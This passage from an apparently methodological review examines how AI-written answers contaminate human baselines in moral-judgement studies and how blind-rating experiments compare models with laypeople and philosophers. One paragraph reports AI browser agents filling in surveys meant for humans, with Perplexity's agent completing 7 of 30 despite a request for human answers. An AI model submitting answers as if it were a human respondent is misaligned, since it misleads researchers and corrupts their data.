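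Both figures have weaknesses. Prolific funded Gordon's study and supplied its detection tool, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's complaint that outsiders cannot check the tool. In the other study, some people may have failed the tests through inattention, which is probably more common at home than in a supervised room. Both studies found large differences between platforms, including some platforms with few agents. Gordon and colleagues also found that differences in the quality of human respondents between types of platform mattered several times more than agents or AI assistance. A researcher collecting moral judgements on a good platform should probably worry more about careless people than about agents.

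Simple countermeasures reduce AI use somewhat. In the experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that AI use fell from 28 to 16 per cent when they asked workers not to use it and showed the text as an image. When Xu and Malkin added a similar request on Prolific, suspected use fell from 4 people in 50 to none, too small a change to rule out chance. Such requests also stopped some commercial AI agents. In February 2026, Claude's browser agent refused all 30 times when a survey included a request for human answers, while Perplexity's completed 7 of 30. Xu and Malkin advise against blocking copy and paste, because it worsened the answers and removes the best evidence of AI use.

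### What AI text does to a comparison

If some "human" answers are AI text, a comparison between models and people is partly a comparison between models. Suppose that 60 per cent of people think the postdoc acted wrongly, and that chatbots always say he did. A researcher collects 100 verdicts, but 30 respondents, whose own views are split in the same way, submit a chatbot's answer. The other 70 give 42 "wrong" verdicts, so the researcher records 72 in total instead of 60.

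A model that always answers "wrong" now appears to agree with 72 per cent of people, when it really agrees with 60 per cent. People also appear to disagree with each other less than they do. Two randomly chosen people agree 52 per cent of the time, but two randomly chosen recorded answers agree about 60 per cent of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). In a small study, the effect depends on how many respondents happen to use AI. If each respondent has an 8 per cent chance of using it, a group of four has a 28 per cent chance of including at least one AI user.

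The same thing can happen with written reasons, because AI answers resemble one another. The summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues classified as AI-written scored 45.6 per cent on a measure of homogeneity, compared with 27.1 per cent for the others. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT with answers they generated with AI, and found the AI text more uniform and more positive. Zulkey reports that the human answers also contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. AI text could therefore hide the shared prejudices that make critics wary of majority opinion.

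Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI answers were longer than the others (a median of 31 words against 12) and covered more themes (a median of four against one). Such answers would raise the human baseline if scoring gave credit for each relevant consideration. But suspected AI users did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67 per cent correct, against 91 per cent), perhaps because they clicked through it themselves without reading. They might therefore lower the baseline if only verdicts were scored. These differences are hard to attribute to AI because the comparison is largely between platforms. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 respondents came from Prolific.

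It also matters whether a respondent used a chatbot to edit an answer or to produce it, and paste records cannot distinguish the two. A respondent who decides that the postdoc was dishonest and asks a chatbot to tidy the sentence has still given her own verdict, though her wording is no longer good evidence of how non-experts write. If she pastes in the case and submits the chatbot's reply, neither the verdict nor the wording may be hers.

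### Who is missing from the sample

Even a sample without AI text represents only some people. Xu and Malkin, for example, accepted only adults in the United States with an approval rate above 98 per cent on earlier work. An English-language survey of paid online respondents leaves out people who do not read English well, people without reliable internet access and most people who have no interest in paid surveys. It also over-represents practised respondents. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey, 40 per cent had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours.

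Education and language affect who can answer, not only who is invited. A long case about reagents and lab notes is harder for someone who left school early. Some respondents also hide where they are. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman in which apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little or no English and wanted the money. Their answers are poor evidence of American opinion, and hardly better evidence of opinion in their own countries if they could not follow the question.

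Removing suspected AI answers can skew the sample further. Men, Black participants, Republicans, college graduates and newcomers to Prolific were more likely to report using AI, so even a perfect filter would remove a larger share of their answers. A ban on AI may also discourage people who need help writing in English.

*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to name the human population they use as the reference. It warns that psychology relies too heavily on educated people from rich, industrialised democracies, who also write a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from. A model may therefore agree well with an American online sample partly because it learned from text by similar people. Such agreement would support a claim about American users of one platform. To make a claim about humans in general, researchers would need samples from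 many countries, with participants answering in their own languages.

### What a study should report about its respondents

Existing reporting standards cover much of what readers need to know about human respondents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of whether AI models pose chemical or biological dangers, calls for reporting the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, would require researchers to disclose the number of human respondents in any survey that uses AI.

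| Item | What to state | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number | People recruited, people analysed and answers per case | Whether a majority could be an accident of sampling |
| Recruitment | Platform, dates, countries, languages, education, training in ethics and entry requirements | Which population the answers describe |
| Pay | Amount per task and per hour, with any bonus | How much effort the task rewarded |
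| Instructions | Full wording, length limits and any differences from the models' instructions | Whether short answers reflect the task |
| Time | Median and spread, for each case if possible | Whether people had time to read and think |
| Exclusions | Rules, when the researchers set them and how many answers each removed | Whether the filtering shaped the result |
| AI use | What the rules allowed, how the researchers checked and how often the check flags text known to be human | How much of the "human" text may come from models |

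All current checks miss some AI-written answers and remove some human ones, so Velutharambath and colleagues recommend reporting results both before and after filtering. In the example with 100 verdicts, a perfect filter would change the share who condemn the postdoc from 72 to 60 per cent. A real filter might give a different figure, but reporting both results would still show readers how much the conclusion depended on filtering.

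## Experiments in which readers rate the answers blind

Five research teams have asked readers to judge AI and human answers to moral questions without telling them who wrote each answer. The models they tested, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The designs matter more than the scores because the teams compared the models with very different human answers.

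### The comparative Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, a computer passes if judges cannot tell its replies from a person's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which judges try to tell a machine's moral discourse from a human's. A machine could fail this test if judges recognised it by how good its answers were, so Allen and colleagues also proposed a comparative Moral Turing Test. In this version, judges say which answers are more moral, and the machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the human ones.

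A pass means little unless the reader knows who wrote the human answers and who the judges were. The same model might pass when compared with hurried survey respondents but fail when compared with philosophers, and a different set of judges might also change the result.

### The Bradley-Terry model

With two sources of answers, researchers can simply count how often readers prefer each one. With seven sources there are 21 possible pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model combines the results into one scale. It gives each source a number β, its coefficient, and assumes that the probability of a reader preferring source *i* to source *j* depends only on the difference between their numbers:

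P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

A computer finds the coefficients that make the readers' actual choices most probable. Only the differences between coefficients affect the probabilities, so researchers can set one source's coefficient to zero. Kilov and colleagues did this for the non-experts, and in one comparison GPT-4o had a coefficient of 0.33. The probability that a reader prefers GPT-4o's answer to the non-expert's is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−0.33), or about 58 per cent. A coefficient of zero would give a probability of 50 per cent, and one of −0.35 would give 41 per cent.

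The model treats quality as a single scale shared by all readers. If half the readers always prefer brief advice and the other half always prefer a long analysis, the two kinds of answer get the same coefficient, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

### GPT-4 against the best student answers

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions of the Moral Turing Test on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral.

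Two raters picked the best student answer for each act. An answer needed at least 150 characters and one moral reason. The raters also considered its general quality and how much they agreed with it. GPT-4 received the same question with a limit of 600 characters, and the researchers kept its first answer every time.

A representative sample of 286 American adults then compared the ten pairs. For each pair, they answered ten questions, such as which author was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, and they could state no preference. The researchers had not mentioned AI, and only seven participants guessed that a machine had written some of the answers.

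Aharoni and colleagues scored each choice of GPT-4's answer as −1 and each choice of the student's answer as +1, so a participant's total for a question could range from −10 to +10. The average total was −2.96 for intelligence, −2.10 for agreement, −1.17 for virtue and 0.01 for compassion. Splitting the "no preference" responses equally between the two sides gives GPT-4 about 65 per cent of the comparisons on intelligence, 60 per cent on agreement, 56 per cent on virtue and 50 per cent on compassion.

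Aharoni and colleagues call the overall effect large, citing a correlation of 0.64. This figure is the test's *z*-score divided by the square root of the number of participants. It reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4 and can be high even if most leaned only slightly. The median participant's overall score was −1.4, which converts to about 57 per cent.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Participants did so correctly 58 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, so GPT-4 failed the original test, although it had passed the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of its answers may have made them identifiable. Participants themselves most often cited word choice and length (70 per cent each).

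None of the ten acts is much of a dilemma. Hardly anyone needs help deciding whether armed robbery is wrong, so the experiment mainly tested how well students and GPT-4 explain a verdict that readers already accept. It provides little evidence about cases such as the laboratory credit dispute, where it is hard to reach a verdict.

### Ordinary Americans and a newspaper ethicist

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the first, 501 raters judged moral explanations written by GPT-3.5 and by a representative sample of Americans. In the second, 900 raters judged the advice that GPT-4o and Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes "The Ethicist", gave on 50 dilemmas.

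Raters scored the models higher in both studies, but not by much. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the differences in the first study as small. In the second, raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but saw no significant difference in nuance.

The researchers' claims became more cautious between the preprint and the published article. The subtitle of the preprint, *Large Language Models as Moral Experts?* (2024), said that GPT-4o "Outperforms Expert Ethicist in Providing Moral Guidance". The preprint also claimed, as Scientific American reported, that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The published title says only that a model "rivals" an expert in "perceived" expertise, which describes the evidence better because the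 ratings record how readers perceived the advice.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also used Appiah's column. They chose 20 dilemmas published after GPT-4's release, so that the model could not have learned Appiah's replies in training. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a sample so that its style would be similar to his.

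In a pilot study, members of the public, business students and a panel of academics and clergy read advice from GPT-4 and Appiah without knowing its source. Some participants rated single pieces of advice, and the average ratings for the two sources did not differ significantly. The others compared a piece from each side by side and chose the more useful one.

| Who chose | Number of choices | Share for GPT-4's advice | Range compatible with the data (95% interval) |
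|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants (Prolific) | 517 | 59.6% | 53 to 67% |
| MBA students | 263 | 51.3% | 43 to 60% |
| Expert panel | 110 | 55.5% | 34 to 75% |

Only the online participants showed a statistically significant preference. Meincke and colleagues report their intervals in log-odds, the scale of the Bradley-Terry coefficients, and the last column converts them into percentages. The expert panel's interval is very wide because only 11 experts made the 110 choices. Experts in general might prefer Appiah's advice by two to one or GPT-4's by three to one. A panel this small cannot establish that experts find the two kinds of advice equally valuable, although Meincke and colleagues write that their pilot did so.

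The online result also shrank in a larger experiment with the same 20 dilemmas. Participants who did not know the source chose GPT-4's advice over Appiah's 53.7 per cent of the time. Others saw the same texts with the source named and chose GPT-4's advice 46.8 per cent of the time, so naming the source turned a small lead for GPT-4 into a small lead for Appiah.

### Published scenarios and new ones

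In the first of two experiments, Kilov and colleagues took 12 short scenarios from four published sources and collected answers from six models and from non-experts. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features of the case, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. A separate group of 590 people compared the answers in pairs and judged which author had done each of these five things better.

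Kilov and colleagues suspected that published scenarios make the task too easy. In an appendix to the longer version of their paper, they say that the scenario's writer has usually removed irrelevant details and used words such as "steal" or "lie" that show what is at stake. The laboratory credit case could be written this way: "A postdoc takes credit for a student's discovery. Was this wrong?" A reader of the full case has to notice that the postdoc's remark to the principal investigator was true but misleading, and that the time the student went home doesn't matter.

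For the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language from unpublished stories, and a moral philosopher chose 12 of the edited stories. This time 12 professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 new raters compared answers from the eight sources. The table shows the significant coefficients as the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the non-expert's.

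| What raters compared | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant features | GPT-4o 58%, o1 56%, DeepSeek 54%, Claude 53% | Claude 41%, Gemini 45%, DeepSeek 47% |
| Weighting them | GPT-4o 57%, o1 56%, Claude 54% | Claude 42%, Gemini 46% |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o 54% | No significant difference |
| Reaching a clear conclusion | Llama 55% | No significant difference |
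| Spotting missing information | DeepSeek 55%, Llama 55%, GPT-4o 54%, Gemini 54% | Gemini ahead |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of the five tasks. On the new scenarios, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of these also did worse at weighting them. The philosophers did not differ significantly from the non-experts on any task, although Kilov and colleagues had predicted they would do better.

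Kilov and colleagues conclude that existing tests overestimate models' moral competence because they don't require models to work out which details matter. That is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than the added detail. The first used published scenarios that the models may have seen in training, which could have helped them. Most raters also lived in North America in the first experiment and in Britain in the second.

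The non-experts were also a different group, and their answers define the zero point of the scale. If the second group wrote better answers, every model's coefficient would fall even if the models' answers were no worse. A cleaner test would give the same people and models two versions of each new scenario, one with the irrelevant detail and one without.

Some of the smaller differences may also be due to chance. The second experiment compared seven sources with the non-experts on five tasks, which makes 35 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, we would expect one or two of these to look significant even if there were no real differences. Claude's two low scores are much too clear to be due to chance, but DeepSeek's 47 per cent could be.

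### Choosing the best human answers

Aharoni et al. and Kilov et al. both showed raters only the best human answers they had collected. In their first experiment, Kilov et al. had four to six non-expert answers per scenario. They looked for answers with substantive moral features and more than a word or two per question, then chose among those by how extensive and persuasive the justifications were.

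If researchers could rank answers perfectly, the best of *n* answers would on average be better than *n*/(*n* + 1) of all answers from the same population. The best of five would be better than about 83 per cent of them, and the best of 68 better than nearly 99 per cent. Real rankings are less accurate, but the selected answers should still be well above average.

People describing the results can easily forget which human answers the experiment used. It compared a chatbot's moral commentary with the best answers from a philosophy class, but in PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, Aharoni says the team wanted to know how such commentary compares with that of a "typical, college-educated American".

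Comparing a model with only the best human answers makes a win stronger evidence for the model, since a model that beats the best of 68 students' answers would presumably beat a typical student's answer by more. A loss is weaker evidence against the model, because it could still beat most of the people whose answers were collected.

If, to take an invented figure, a typical non-expert answer were 0.5 below the selected ones on the Bradley-Terry scale, raters would prefer GPT-4o's account of the relevant features in the published scenarios to the typical answer about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent against the selected ones. On the new scenarios, Claude would be worse than the best non-experts but better than the typical one. Its coefficient relative to the typical answer would be −0.35 + 0.5 = 0.15, so its share would rise from 41 to 54 per cent.

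Selection may also have affected the comparison with the philosophers. In the second experiment, 22 non-experts each answered three of the 12 scenarios, an average of 5.5 answers per scenario to choose from, while the philosophers provided only three. If quality were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, always choosing the best answer would yield non-expert answers about 1.2 standard deviations above their group's average and philosophers' answers about 0.85 above theirs. The philosophers' answers could therefore be a third of a standard deviation better on average, and the selected answers from the two groups would still be about equally good.

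When respondents are paid and recruited online, choosing the most extensive answer as the "best non-expert answer" also risks choosing one written partly by a chatbot. In the drone survey by Xu and Malkin, suspected AI answers were longer and covered more themes, so a selector would favour them. If 8 per cent of respondents used AI, as in their Prolific sample, a set of five or six answers would include at least one AI-assisted answer more than a third of the time.

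Selecting answers is reasonable for testing whether a model can match good human work. Measuring ordinary human performance requires using either a random answer from each set or every answer. Raters could also compare the selected answers with the rejected ones to show how far above average the selected answers were.

### Whether raters can recognise expertise

Adding an expert to the comparison also tests the raters. Laboratory scientists include a sample that should give a positive result, and if it doesn't, they suspect the test. Philosophers' answers could serve the same purpose if philosophers were known to reason better about moral problems, because raters should then prefer their answers. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, the raters had no clear preference.

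Philosophers may be no better than other people at this task. Researchers have also tested this possibility by studying philosophers' own judgements. Another explanation is that the philosophers were better and the raters failed to see it. Raters who believed that division always makes numbers smaller would probably prefer a confident wrong explanation to a correct one, and raters without training in ethics might likewise miss a distinction that a philosopher would value. The experiment cannot show which of these two possibilities is true.

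A model that matches the professional philosophers has not shown expert-level reasoning, because the philosophers' answers did not differ significantly from the selected non-expert answers from Prolific at finding the relevant features. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama matched the philosophers, but they did not differ significantly from the non-experts either.

Dillion and colleagues compared the public with GPT-3.5 and Appiah with GPT-4o in separate studies, so nobody knows whether the raters would have preferred Appiah's advice to an ordinary American's. If not, GPT-4o's small lead over him would be much less impressive. Appiah is also only one expert, and he writes for newspaper readers, so his column may not show how ethicists in general would answer.

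Raters also disagree with one another. Kilov and colleagues report that an average of 72 to 73 per cent of raters sided with the majority on each item. Some of this agreement arises by chance, because every vote produces a majority unless it is tied. If eight raters, the minimum the researchers planned for each item, voted by coin toss, the larger side would contain 64 per cent of them on average. The raters agreed more than chance would predict, but often not by much.

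Expert raters could help explain these results. If philosophers reading blind clearly preferred other philosophers' answers and the public did not, the two groups would be using different standards. This would not show whose standard was better, since philosophers might be rewarding the style they were trained in. The study by Meincke and colleagues included an expert panel, but its 11 members were too few to show whether experts judge differently from the public.

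### Length and style

In the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324, so GPT-4 had about 25 per cent more room for reasons. Even a weak preference for longer answers could produce a result as large as these studies found. If the model's answer is longer in eight pairs out of ten, and length alone leads readers to choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, they will choose the model's answer 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4).

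Style may also matter. In the robbery example, the student writes that the robber took money from "a hard-working person", a detail that is not in the scenario. GPT-4 writes of the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader might prefer GPT-4's answer because it names a relevant right or because it sounds more educated, and the ratings do not show which. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference to style.

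For *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected yes-or-no answers with short justifications from 30 people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family. The questions included moral dilemmas, such as the trolley and footbridge cases, and questions with no moral content. Raters, who knew that some answers came from AI, guessed the source of each answer and said whether they agreed with it.

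Raters agreed more with the models than with people on dilemmas that involve harming someone directly, such as pushing a person off the footbridge, but more with people on the questions without moral content. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers to shorten them and add typing errors. In the direct-harm dilemmas, 77 new raters showed no preference for the rewritten answers over human ones.

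This is only weak evidence that polish explained the preference. The older model's answers had no statistically significant lead in these dilemmas even before they were rewritten. The newer model's answers did, but the researchers didn't rewrite those. Shortening an answer can also remove some of its reasons, so a drop in agreement may not be due to style. Garcia and colleagues also found that length and typing errors affected whether raters thought an answer came from AI, but did not in themselves predict whether raters agreed with it.

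Raters also agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whoever had written them. Hiding the source therefore does not fully remove prejudice if readers can guess the source from the style. Almost nobody guessed in the experiment by Aharoni and colleagues, but readers who have since become familiar with chatbots might recognise the same prose and rate it lower. A model's score could then fall over time even if its answers stayed the same.

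Researchers can reduce these effects by giving everyone the same word limit. Kilov and colleagues suggest having models rephrase the human answers, or having people rephrase the models' answers. But a model may add considerations that the original writer never mentioned, as happened in Du and colleagues' experiment. Someone would have to check that each rewritten answer makes the same points as the original, and ideally raters would judge both versions.

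### From preferred to better reasoned

Blind ratings show which answers readers preferred. Concluding from them that an AI reasons better about morality also requires assuming that readers can recognise good moral reasoning and that the text they read is good evidence of how its author reasons. In Falk's *Should we take moral advice from AIs?*, an article that discusses the comparisons with "The Ethicist", the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff says that language models' moral reasoning is "way better" than an average human's, a claim that blind ratings alone cannot support.

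Training overlap is one reason to doubt the second premise. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns Dillion and colleagues used may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended. GPT-4o could then have been trained on Appiah's reply to a dilemma, along with readers' comments on it, before giving its own advice. A reader could not tell whether the model had worked out its answer or partly remembered it. Meincke and colleagues avoided this problem by using newer columns. GPT-4 may still have learned from Appiah's earlier writing, but so might a human student of ethics, and applying old arguments to a new case is a normal part of moral reasoning.

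Raters also see only one answer per question from each source, so they cannot notice if a model would contradict itself. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found two biases that such a test would miss. Models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people do, and they had a systematic bias between "yes" and "no" that people did not show (PsyPost, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

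The second bias means that the wording of a question can change the advice. In the credit case, one person might ask, "Should the student take this to the principal investigator?" and another might ask, "Should the student keep this to herself?" A model biased towards "no" could answer "no" to both and justify each answer fluently. Two groups of raters might each prefer the model's answer to a human one, even though the model's two answers conflict. Maier told PsyPost that models' answers can seem compelling without being more sound, and cited the comparison with the expert ethicist as an example.

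The wording of the rating question matters too. Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful, and Aharoni and colleagues asked, among other things, which author was the better person. Advice can be useful because it is kind or clearly set out, even if its argument has a gap. Kilov and colleagues came closest to asking about reasoning, since their raters judged five parts of the task separately. Only one of the six models beat the non-experts at giving reasons in the first experiment, and none did in the second.

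Preference is still worth measuring in its own right, because people who ask a chatbot for moral advice have to decide whether to trust it. These experiments show that many would find its answers at least as good as a person's. Aharoni and colleagues fear that people may therefore accept harmful moral guidance uncritically. That danger would be greater if the answers were persuasive but poorly reasoned.

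### Why text comparison gives a different picture

In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, blind readers rated non-experts' answers about as highly as philosophers' answers. Du and colleagues instead compared the text of the answers, and found that non-experts' answers differed more from experts' answers than the models' answers did.

The two results are compatible, because an answer can differ greatly from an expert's in wording and content and still seem just as good to a reader. In the credit case, most readers would probably say that the expert commentary covers more of the relevant considerations than the invented answer does. But many might think the invented answer, which is short and tells the student what to do, would be more useful to her the next morning.

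The two studies' non-expert answers also differed. Du and colleagues used all the answers from four people and had a language model rewrite them. Kilov and colleagues picked the best of several answers and asked everyone to work through the same five tasks, which would have drawn out considerations that people leave out of a free response. Their scenarios were about everyday relationships, which most adults have experience with, while Du and colleagues' cases were about research ethics, where knowing how laboratories assign credit or how drug trials work is an advantage.

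Low similarity scores are therefore poor evidence that readers would find non-expert answers worse. The draw with the philosophers does little to show that non-experts would do as well on research ethics. A direct test would have readers of the 51 Georgia cases compare the original non-expert answers, unselected and unedited, with expert answers of similar length. Some readers should be working scientists or research ethicists, who would be more likely to notice mistakes about how a laboratory works.

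## Studies of whether professional ethicists judge better

In the study by Kilov and colleagues, blind ratings could not show whether the philosophers reasoned no better than the non-experts or whether readers missed the difference. Studying how ethicists themselves judge cases can help answer that question. The results matter because the case for replacing non-expert reference answers with expert ones assumes that the expert answers are better.

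### Knowledge, reasoning and verdicts

An ethicist might have three advantages over other people. She might know more of the arguments about a problem and the objections to them. She might reason better about a case by noticing which details matter and ignoring those that don't. Or she might reach the correct verdict more often.

A person can have one of these advantages without the others. Someone who has read widely on scientific credit may still side with the postdoc because she runs a laboratory herself. A technician who hasn't studied the subject may see at once that the postdoc misled his boss.

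Some philosophers also use "moral expert" for a person who behaves better than others. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* distinguishes this sense from that of a person who gives better guidance. An evaluator who needs reference answers wants guidance, so the experts' private conduct matters little.

### Singer's argument and the objections to it

When Peter Singer published *Moral Experts* (1972), many leading philosophers denied that moral expertise existed. Singer quotes one who found it "silly, as well as presumptuous" for philosophers to pose as champions of virtue, and another who said they have no special information about right and wrong.

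Singer replied that a sound moral decision takes more than information. A person has to gather the facts, work out which are relevant, combine them with her moral principles and guard against her own bias. Singer argued that moral philosophers are practised at spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and can think about moral questions full time, so they should reach sound conclusions more often than people without these advantages.

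The argument moves from knowledge and reasoning to verdicts, and that last step is its weakest. Good reasoning from a mistaken principle leads reliably to mistaken verdicts. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both reason flawlessly about the footbridge case and reach opposite conclusions, so if the case has a correct answer, one of them is wrong. Also, one of Singer's three advantages, more time, is not a skill. Anyone can have it, including an online respondent whom a researcher pays for an hour instead of five minutes.

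Schuster and Kilov stress that there is no test for settling disagreements between philosophers. Another objection concerns how philosophers build their theories. They usually test them against common moral judgements, as in reflective equilibrium. If the theories get their support from ordinary people's judgements, philosophers seem to have no basis for claiming to know better than ordinary people. A defender of Singer can answer that common judgements conflict, and that someone who finds and resolves these conflicts has improved on the judgements she started from.

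*An empirical perspective on moral expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority, like Singer, believe in moral expertise and in philosophers' contribution to it. They have an obvious interest in believing this, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is true. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) makes the more modest claim that philosophers help other people make informed choices by showing the theoretical advantages and disadvantages of each position, which people may still weigh differently. That role requires knowledge of the arguments but no special ability to reach the right verdict.

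### The effect of order and wording

Researchers can test the reliability of philosophers' moral verdicts without an agreed set of correct answers by checking whether irrelevant factors change them. For example, the order in which someone reads a set of cases has no bearing on whether it is wrong to push a person off a footbridge. If the order changes readers' verdicts, those verdicts are to that extent unreliable.

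Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. One pair was the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. People who read the footbridge case first tend to condemn pushing someone, and then judge flipping the switch more harshly to match. People who read the switch case first tend to accept flipping the switch, but still condemn pushing. The order affects how many people rate the two acts as morally equal. The effect was about as large among philosophers, including the 91 who had a doctorate in philosophy and worked on ethics, as among everyone else.

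The same researchers then looked for conditions under which expertise would help. For *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Some participants read a version of the footbridge case in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

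This study also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. One plan saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" under each plan, and others read how many would "die", with equivalent numbers. A similar scenario described a nuclear accident.

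| Group | What the researchers counted | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-academics (2012) | Rated the two trolley cases the same | 53% (switch first) | 68% (switch second) |
| Academics outside philosophy (2012) | As above | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers (2012) | As above | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD who work on ethics (2012) | As above | 50% | 75% |
| Professors specialising in ethics (2015) | As above | 26% | 56% |
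| All other philosophers (2015) | As above | 42% | 52% |
| Non-philosophers (2015) | Chose the risky plan | 43% ("saved") | 83% ("die") |
| Philosophers (2015) | As above | 32% | 79% |

On a seven-point scale of moral badness, participants in the 2015 study rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average when they read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. The effect size, *d*, was 0.62 of the typical spread between individuals. For pushing, *d* was only 0.18. By comparison, McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgements and found an average *d* of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after they allowed for journals' preference for publishing positive results.

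The study was large enough to detect even small differences, but it found none between philosophers and the comparison group in how much order and wording affected their judgments. Reflection, familiarity with the cases, a previously stable opinion and self-declared expertise on the problem did not reduce these effects either. Ethics professors shifted more than the other philosophers, but the analysis included only 99 of them, and their true shift could plausibly be anywhere between about 12 and 48 percentage points. The result is therefore poor evidence that specialists are more suggestible.

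In the disease and nuclear scenarios, about 56 per cent of philosophers chose the risky plan, averaged over the two wordings. If one plan is morally right, then either 44 or 56 per cent of them chose the wrong one, which is close to chance. But both plans save 200 people on average, so perhaps neither is better and the wording only affects how people choose between equal options. In that case, the result doesn't show that philosophers would waver over a clearer case. Even so, an evaluator who used their verdicts as an answer key would get a different key depending on how the question was phrased.

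### Principles chosen after the verdict

The 2012 study also raised doubts about whether experts' reasons are more dependable than their verdicts. At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that using a death as a means to a good end is worse than causing one as a side effect. Philosophers often cite it to explain why flipping the switch is acceptable and pushing is not. Schwitzgebel (2012) reported in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, that 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the switch case first, but only 46 per cent after reading the footbridge case first. When the order of a second pair of cases worked in the same direction, the gap grew to 70 against 28 per cent. Among ethicists with doctorates, it was 62 against 29 per cent.

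Schwitzgebel interprets this result to mean that some philosophers reached verdicts for the same reasons as everyone else and then picked a principle to justify them. The 2015 study did not reproduce the result. In that study, 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading the switch case first and 62 per cent after reading it second. The two questionnaires contained different cases, which might explain the change, but the finding is too fragile to support much. An argument that someone thought of after reaching a verdict can also be a good one, so an evaluator who wants a list of sound considerations can use it without knowing what led its author to the verdict.

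In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends ethicists against these experiments by arguing that skill with thought experiments shows only when people consider the scenarios in context. The response times in the 2015 study support him. Participants spent a median of 49 seconds on the first trolley case without special instructions, and 98 seconds when told to reflect. An ethicist writing a commentary on a teaching case can take days and discuss it with colleagues, as the panel behind the Georgia cases seems to have done. The experiments are good evidence against treating an ethicist's quick reaction as authoritative, but they did not test considered written answers.

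A closer test would give the credit case to several panels of ethicists. Some panels would read a version that opens with the postdoc's months of planning, and others a version that opens with the student's late night. If the panels' written recommendations depended on the opening, expert commentaries would have the same weakness as the quick ratings.

### Evidence that training helps

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found some advantage for ethicists. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five biases, using one scenario for each bias. In one scenario, a shark is heading for five swimmers. A man on the pier can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether he should make a noise "which will result in" either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed.

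Averaged over the five scenarios, the wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The preprint of *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (Wiegmann and Horvath, 2020) reports that philosophers were less biased than laypeople in two scenarios, the one with the shark and one modelled on the disease problem.

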